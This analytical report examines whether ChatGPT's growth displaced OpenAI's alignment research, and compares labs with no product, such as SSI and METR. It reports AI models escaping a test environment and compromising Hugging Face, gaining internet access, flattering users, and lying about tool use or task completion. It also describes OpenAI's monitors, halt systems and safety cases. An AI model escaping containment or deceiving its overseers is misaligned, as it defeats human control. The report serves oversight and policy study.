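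OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power, though people often shorten this to 20% of the company's total, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* does. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise exactly, the team's share would have shrunk as ChatGPT grew. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put the company's computing power at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. The calculation is rough, because the computing power OpenAI had "secured" may have included orders that hadn't arrived.

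The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, helps explain why it needed large models. To simulate people supervising a more capable system, the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. If GPT-4 had copied its supervisor's mistakes, it would have ended up no better than GPT-2. The researchers used a method that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels, and it then typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. But the method didn't work on the data about people's preferences that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT, which was a harder test than the standard benchmarks.

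Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that he said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In a second Fortune report a few days later, people familiar with the team said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors, and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%.

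OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. Alignment research continued. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the work, and when he left for Anthropic three months later, he wrote that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. The studies of real conversations that OpenAI published in 2026 also came from its alignment researchers.

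Superalignment is the strongest case that a product displaced alignment research at OpenAI, because both the plan and the end of the team were public. The link to ChatGPT is weaker. The processors that Superalignment didn't get may have served ChatGPT's customers, or they may have trained the next model, which OpenAI wanted for research as well as for sale. Office politics could also explain part of it, since Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, lost his influence after he voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and Altman returned within days. Leike was well placed to know and he blamed products, so displacement is probably at least part of the explanation. But he didn't say where the processors went, so the case only partly meets the third requirement.

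Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, some of the research continued, but fewer people outside OpenAI could learn from it or check it. This would be hard to trace to ChatGPT's growth, because a company can have many reasons to avoid bad publicity.

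### Which teams closed, and what did they do?

AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, two teams that ended after Superalignment, had different jobs from it, though critics often list the three together. AGI Readiness worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for more powerful AI, and it ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Mission Alignment lasted 16 months, until February 2026. It had six or seven members, whose job was to help OpenAI's staff and the public understand the company's mission. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, but the two teams were similar mostly in name. OpenAI described its end as routine reorganisation and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". According to Gizmodo, he resigned later in 2026.

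Neither closure passes the three-part test. Brundage's team had a plan of work, but his departure was the immediate cause of its closure. Mission Alignment had no programme of alignment experiments to give up. Its closure may have left fewer people at OpenAI with time to think about the company's purpose, but it isn't evidence that anyone stopped studying how to control AI.

A larger change came a few days after Achiam resigned. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke's teams had worked on aligning OpenAI's models, on reward systems that score answers against written rules, and on tests for dangerous abilities. Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about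 models, products and launches.

Suppose testers discover two days before a launch that a model lies about whether it has finished its work. If they report to someone who is also responsible for releasing the model on time, that person has a reason to let it through. Critics therefore worry that safety teams inside research will have less power to delay a product. Chen's arrangement does make late objections harder, but it also makes early fixes easier, because testers involved from the start might notice the lying weeks sooner, when there is still time to change the training.

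OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, a safety researcher who was already its head of alignment, rather than under the head of a product, and that choice matters a good deal. Even a separate safety team couldn't have stopped a launch on its own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, a group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

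Chen also gave a reason that comes close to meeting the third requirement. He told Wired that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles "have come down greatly in turn", which made safety work harder to coordinate. So the company's own explanation connects the reorganisation to how often it releases products. The reorganisation changed who reported to whom, but OpenAI didn't announce that anyone would stop studying a particular question. Gizmodo was suspicious of the repeated departures but acknowledged there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

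### Testing in a week and the "code red"

The best-documented case of a launch date reducing the time for safety work is from May 2024, the month Superalignment ended. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and that staff had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The product launch clearly reduced the time for testing one model, but it didn't lead OpenAI to abandon a line of research.

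Staff time came under more obvious pressure in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in a memo to employees. Google had just released Gemini 3, a strong competitor. According to The Information and The Wall Street Journal, Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and more personal. He encouraged employees to transfer to the effort temporarily and arranged daily calls for those in charge of it. To make room, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on Pulse, which writes users a personal morning update.

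The code red passes all three parts of the test as a change in the company's plans. Altman wrote that his reason was competition. But the projects OpenAI is known to have postponed were all commercial, including advertising. Some safety researchers may also have moved to ChatGPT, but no public record confirms or rules this out.

Altman's instructions for improving ChatGPT are more worrying for alignment than the transfers. The Journal later reported that his memo called for "better use of user signals", which it said meant training more on users' one-click reactions. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update partly because of that kind of training. It had since added tests for sycophancy, so it wasn't necessarily repeating the mistake. Still, when competition was fiercest, the company wanted to use more of this data even though its own safety work had given it reason to distrust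 it.

OpenAI's measure of success pushed in the same direction. Two months before the code red, it had set its target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. There's no sign that OpenAI judged its alignment researchers by this ChatGPT goal, but it could affect them indirectly. If a safety researcher proposes a change that makes people use ChatGPT less, the people who have to approve it may be the ones who would miss their target because of it.

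### What users got back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised that paying customers could have GPT-4o back, and he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about what they liked in it. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

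OpenAI had wanted to simplify a confusing menu of models, and hadn't presented the removal as a safety decision. Nor did it cancel any research. But a small group of attached customers quickly changed what OpenAI sold, even though the model they wanted was known for flattering people.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints that it was too formal, and said its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. This is roughly how a sycophancy test should be used, to limit how far the company will go to please people. But outsiders could not verify the result, and a test for flattery may not detect the attachment that had made people protest.

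Advertising was one reason that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI. She announced her resignation in The New York Times in February 2026, as the company began to introduce advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported her argument that people had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI said it would label advertisements and wouldn't let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig thought the company was following Facebook's path, and she feared that these promises wouldn't last because it was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

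Hitzig's argument concerns what OpenAI might do later, so the first advertisements couldn't prove it right or wrong. But the incentive is real, because a chatbot that carries advertising earns more when people spend longer with it. If OpenAI's researchers found that some users would be better off with shorter conversations, acting on that would reduce advertising revenue. Hitzig also wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She saw the company from the inside, but this is a general impression, and she doesn't identify a case where OpenAI dropped a planned project to protect advertising revenue.

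### When users supply the research topics

ChatGPT's clearest effect on OpenAI's safety research was to add to its agenda. After the sycophancy incident in April 2025, OpenAI explained that the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. It had also tested answers about suicide and health. It tested for hallucinations and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. None of these tests would have caught a model that was bad for a well-meaning person who liked it.

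Along with the new sycophancy tests, OpenAI promised to give personal advice more attention in its safety work. By October 2025 it had consulted more than 170 clinicians about how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. It also expanded its standard tests for new models to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide.

OpenAI estimated that month that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Among 800 million users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The work mattered because so many people were affected, but the low rates made it difficult. If a program recognised everyone in the second group and wrongly flagged only 1% of everybody else, it would correctly flag 150 out of 100,000 users and wrongly flag about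 1,000. Roughly seven out of eight alarms would be false. A company with a few thousand users might never have noticed the problem, and it would have had far too few cases to study.

This change passes the three-part test. OpenAI has described what its launch tests covered before and what it added. It said it made the change because people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

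It is harder to say whether that corrected the agenda or pulled it towards present customers. People were already coming to harm, or at least turning to ChatGPT when they were in danger, and OpenAI's tests had a large gap. The subject is also relevant to long-term alignment, because someone who depends on a chatbot is badly placed to judge it, and the overseers of a much more capable system could be in the same position. OpenAI's alignment researchers already track emotional dependence in their forecasts.

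Customers may also have too much influence on safety research. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths, and state attorneys general are investigating it, so the company would have had to work on distressed users whatever its researchers thought most important. Failures that haven't happened yet don't lead to lawsuits, so a laboratory could become very good at supporting people in distress without knowing how to supervise a system that is deliberately deceiving it. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, also left OpenAI, about a year after Brundage.

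OpenAI now does both kinds of work. In the autumn of 2026, its *Safety* news page listed new protections for teenagers a few days before a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The page doesn't show how many people or processors each project gets. Showing that the newer subject had displaced the older one would require a record of researchers moving from one to the other, and no such record is public. From what is known, the additions look mostly like a correction. The sycophancy tests, for example, cover a fault that would matter just as much in a far more capable model.

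### Stopping the training runs

The strongest evidence that safety can still take priority over growth at OpenAI comes from the second half of 2026. The events began with an accident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework.

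On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers gathered more evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and from its other systems. Much research had to wait until engineers could move it to the more secure setting, and they moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI said the effort had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

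OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or fragment, and pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators, which examine what the model did with its tools and, where possible, its written reasoning. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If it reports a serious breach and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. Fortune (2026) pointed out that a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of its goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

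OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. This differs from the 20% it promised Superalignment, which was for research into unsolved problems. Monitoring applies the best methods available now, and the computing power it needs rises and falls with the amount of activity OpenAI monitors. It is harder to neglect than a research budget because a run that requires monitoring can't go ahead without it, but it doesn't guarantee computing power for developing new methods.

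A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to continue with. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring some such document before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It's hard to be as rigorous about an AI model as about an aircraft, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

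The pauses fail the three-part test, and that counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI changed its training plans because of a security breach and the abilities of its own models, and no customer had asked for a delay. It held back models it meant to sell when it had more demand than it could serve. In September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At about the same time, Altman was discussing a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The shortage is good evidence that customers' use competes with OpenAI's other work for processors, but it doesn't show how much processor time safety research got.

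OpenAI also had business reasons to be careful. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and connected it with the risk of losing more researchers. An OpenAI investor told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best people. Top researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees told Curi that they had also helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the company's policy to the progress of its own technology.

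So ChatGPT's growth puts competing pressures on OpenAI. The company needs customers to pay for its computers, but it also needs researchers to build the next model, and many of them care about safety. Their influence has limits. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Researchers' influence also depends on OpenAI being unable to replace them, which may change as AI does more of the research.

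### Is the culture the problem?

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thought all this fell well short. He announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, two days after the second pause ended. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

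Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). That approach works while mistakes are as easy to reverse as the April 2025 update was, but mistakes do more harm as models become more capable. Robinson pointed to OpenAI's failure to keep its models under control during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use several layers of protection and slow planning so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought OpenAI couldn't take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), and he said in an interview that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken'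 tech culture*).

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than the company could safely manage. The same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests.

Robinson was there, and his account links launches directly to a lack of care. It still doesn't pass the three-part test, because he was describing how OpenAI works, not a research plan it gave up. His main example also came from testing, and a laboratory with no customers could have had the same accident. Such a laboratory would have had less reason to hurry, though, and that part of his argument does concern the product.

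Both pauses followed a failure, so they fit his description of a company that learns by trial and error. The cancelled launch is better evidence in the company's favor, because OpenAI found the problem in testing, before customers got the model, and accepted the result. In April 2025 it had gone ahead with a launch despite its testers' doubts.

Outsiders may soon be able to judge some of this. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let four organisations work inside the company, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are assessing its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessments don't cover how OpenAI divides its processors between ChatGPT's customers and alignment research, which an outsider would need to know to settle the argument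 over Superalignment.

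## What do researchers gain and lose by having no product?

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. In its founding statement, SSI promised to have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said this would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". SSI still planned to make AI more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so it stayed in the race to build superintelligence without selling other products along the way.

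### What a product uses up

Sutskever defended the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, much less than its rivals, but Sutskever thought the gap in resources for research was smaller than it looked. He said that rivals used much of their computing power to run finished models for customers, needed engineers and salespeople, and had their researchers spend time on product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that companies like OpenAI had to split this among many projects.

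Sutskever also argued that a new idea doesn't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in AI, used two graphics processors. The experiments in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people tested it at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed.

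SSI has since reached that stage. In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and would help increase its computing power tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Having no product let SSI delay its need for huge computers but not avoid it. Anthropic sells Claude mainly because it has the same need.

### Sutskever's second thoughts

When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "maybe". He still saw the advantage of avoiding the "rat race", in which competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI in use. He said most people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine it by reading an essay. Over the previous year he had started to put more weight on releasing AI early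 and in stages, and he said this might change SSI's plans.

He added that even a laboratory that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually. He imagined the system as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the job. If he's right, the system would do much of its learning after release, so testing it beforehand couldn't show whether it was safe.

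Patel argued more broadly for early release, saying that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. ChatGPT's history supports this, since OpenAI wasn't looking for calculator hacking when the behaviour first appeared. SSI's staff could supply some realistic use, as OpenAI's employees did for its simulation of coding agents, but a few dozen AI researchers won't ask for everything that 800 million people do. The comparison with aeroplanes works only for failures that people notice and survive. If a superintelligent system hid its aims, people might not be able to correct it after a failure, which is the best argument for solving as much as possible before release.

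### Investors instead of customers

SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that by July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion and was worth $32 billion, though it had not released a notable model or research paper. SSI's investors presumably expect a return eventually. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was concentrating on research and "the answer to that question will reveal itself".

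Sutskever has resisted selling SSI, which would be an easy way to repay its investors. In July 2025, he acknowledged rumours that other companies wanted to buy SSI and told its team and investors that it would carry on with its work. Gross had just left SSI, and he went to Meta's new superintelligence laboratory.

Nvidia can also benefit before SSI sells anything. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* points out that the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google as a supplier. The companies didn't disclose the size of the investment, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict. If SSI spends much of that on Nvidia's processors, Nvidia can be patient about a product, though it has less reason to be patient with research that needs few processors.

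In practice, SSI's investors may be less patient. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an unattributed estimate in August that some of them, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia, were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. One investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI would release its first language model within days, but no report of a release followed. The forecasting firm FutureSearch gave SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and a 40% chance of having shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

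Even if Globes is right about the pressure, outsiders can't tell whether it has changed SSI's research, because SSI has published almost nothing about what it planned to study. Nvidia got a rare look at the research before investing, but alignment researchers elsewhere can't check the work, build on it or point out mistakes. SSI's isolation from customers has therefore also cut it off from most of the people who could tell whether its methods are safe.

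### Why Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit with no customers or shareholders. It studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and publishes its results for governments and the public to use.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He writes that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building but felt trapped, because less careful people would take their place if they stopped.

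Benton doesn't describe any project that Anthropic cancelled or any result that it suppressed, and he says the problem isn't confined to one company. His main objection is that outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier of AI development. A company could lose control of its systems, or set off runaway progress, without the public ever finding out. Benton thinks governments won't restrain AI companies while outsiders lack this information. He wants companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let independent assessors check whether they follow adequate safety rules. He hopes METR can show that such checks are possible.

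Researchers at an organization with no product have less direct influence over how models are trained. A researcher at Anthropic who finds that a training method makes Claude dishonest can ask colleagues to change it. A researcher at METR can find the same fault only if Anthropic provides enough access, and can then only publish the finding or try to persuade Anthropic to act.

### Who pays METR, and what do companies provide?

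Donations provide most of METR's income. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, along with several foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has never taken money from AI companies, but it accepts "significant free tokens", or free use of their models. It also relies on the companies for access to models that aren't public.

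In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples included the free access and METR's willingness to accept gifts from some employees of AI laboratories, provided the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since stopped taking donations from anyone who works at a frontier company. She also said that METR's fundraising limited its hiring, especially as AI companies were offering so much more money. The companies that sell ChatGPT and Claude compete for the same people, which makes independent research more expensive even for organisations that have nothing to do with those products.

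A research group without a product can come to depend on its donors instead. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists three grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in 2026, worth about $26 million in total. A group that gets that much from one donor has reason to care what the donor thinks of its research, much as a company cares what its largest customer thinks.

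Once a developer releases a model, METR can test it without asking permission. It did this with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But many of the risks METR studies arise inside companies, before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review private evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies could then approve which private evidence it published, according to METR's announcement in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

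That condition may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but readers can't easily tell whether a fact was left out because it was a trade secret or because it was embarrassing. METR also limits what its own staff can know. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

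### Can public conversations replace private ones?

Outsiders also lack the conversations that people have with released products. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, could substitute for this data. WildChat's creators gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations with identifying details removed.

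Sheahan and Carroll took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations and used deployment simulation, in which a newer model rewrites the last reply, with five OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5 then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared the rates with their best estimates from real ChatGPT use, which drew on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

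The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.6. If a behaviour occurs in 10 out of 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 36 or about 3. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can separate common problems from rare ones, since the real rates differed by a factor of up to about 10,000, but they can't show whether a new model lies twice as often as the last. By Sheahan and Carroll's measure, the errors were 1.86 times as large as when OpenAI replayed each model's own conversations, which is close to a best case.

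WildChat also revealed differences between models. The researchers ranked the five models on each kind of misbehaviour, and the rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared about as often in the WildChat conversations as in real use.

These results are surprising because people in 2023 were using chatbots that are now obsolete, and those who agree to publish their conversations probably leave out sensitive matters. But the age of the conversation probably matters less than the age of the model. The new model writes the reply that the grader sees, so any bad behavior it learned in training can still appear. The old conversation only has to supply a realistic request, and people who want an email rewritten or some numbers added up probably ask much as they did in 2023. The errors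 were largest where people's use of ChatGPT had changed most, which fits this explanation.

Six of the 19 categories had the most to do with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Forecast errors in those six were about 37 times as large as in the other 13. A few very large errors probably account for much of that difference, since many forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat has very little of the long, tool-heavy work in which these failures occur. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The forecasts were also compared with ChatGPT, where agents do much less of the work than in Codex, so WildChat could be an even worse guide to coding agents.

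Companies also usually hide a model's chain of thought, which makes research harder for outsiders. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The largest increase was in forecasts for concealed uncertainty, where errors were about three times as large. A confident answer can look the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

In a separate test, Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Petri tests for serious dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight, so this could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about those dangers.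 But Petri's overall scores could depend mainly on common faults, such as made-up facts and poor refusals, and they don't know which explanation is right. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out favouritism.

WildChat gives universities and nonprofits a useful way to check ordinary chatbots and publish the results without anyone's permission. However, only OpenAI could establish how accurate it was, because only OpenAI had the private conversations to compare it with. As people's use of chatbots changes, somebody inside a company will have to repeat the comparison, or outsiders won't know how far to trust their results.

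METR is collecting newer conversations in a similar way. Its *Privacy Notice* (2026) mentions AI Cohort, a service that gives people free access to an openly available model in exchange for the use of their conversations in safety research. In effect, METR has found it useful to run a small product, though it has no sales to protect.

### Outside researchers study Claude's users

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that let outside researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR use its data (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic selected the partners, who chose their own research questions. Each partner studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May in the Claude app or Claude Code.

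The researchers used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. After the same legal and privacy review that Anthropic applies to its own studies, they received only categories and the percentage of conversations in each. A team at Imperial College London separately audited the privacy of the shared data, and Anthropic released the combined figures to the public.

The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work with real consequences, which was more than earlier research had suggested. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. In the Oxford group's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

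METR's study shows how much these methods depend on the product they examine. To calculate the time saved, METR asked Claude how long each task would have taken without AI. METR checked such guesses against recorded times from an earlier study of programmers and found a correlation. But if Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and the savings would still be badly exaggerated.

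The partners' contracts were fairly generous and let them publish results that Anthropic didn't like. Anthropic could review a study only to protect users' privacy, keep its own secrets, avoid helping people break its rules, and check the research for accuracy. Accuracy is the loosest ground, since a company that dislikes a finding will often believe it's inaccurate. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why.

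None of the three groups set out to measure how often Claude deceives people or ignores instructions. The pilot therefore didn't test Anthropic's promise in the hardest case, an outside study that might drive away customers. Two of the three groups also hadn't finished writing up their work when Anthropic described the pilot.

Because outsiders couldn't read Claude users' conversations, they first tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions sorted WildChat's casual conversations correctly but produced misleading categories when the researchers applied them to Claude's users. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive, and is still deciding whether it can expand it.

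### Access in exchange for control

| | Frontier company with a product | SSI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Needs customers and investors | Needs investors | Needs donors, and companies' permission to test private models |
| Realism | Its own users' conversations | No customers to learn from | Public conversations, AI Cohort and whatever companies share |
| Money | Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in one quarter | More than $7 billion raised in total | Mostly donations |
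| Freedom to publish | The company decides | SSI decides, and has published almost nothing | Free to publish on public models, but companies approve the use of private evidence |

Neither SSI nor METR has a product, but they have little else in common. SSI has the money to train large models and can wait years before showing anyone the results. METR can't train a frontier model, and its work is useful only if other people can read it. SSI's arrangement is probably better for a researcher who wants to try an unfashionable approach to alignment, but it's almost useless to someone who wants to know whether a company's safety claims are true.

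METR can publish most freely about models that anyone can use, but it may know little more about them than a well-informed customer does. It learns most about unreleased models, where a company can refuse to let it publish the evidence. An evaluator that offends a company might also lose its access next time, and that risk can affect how it words a report even if the company has made no threat.

More donations wouldn't solve this problem, because companies control access to their models no matter who funds the testing. A law could solve it by requiring companies to admit independent assessors, as both Benton and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed in different forms. METR then wouldn't need to stay on good terms with a company to keep testing its models. The law would also have to specify who decides what is confidential. Otherwise, companies could let the assessors in and still control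 what the public learns.
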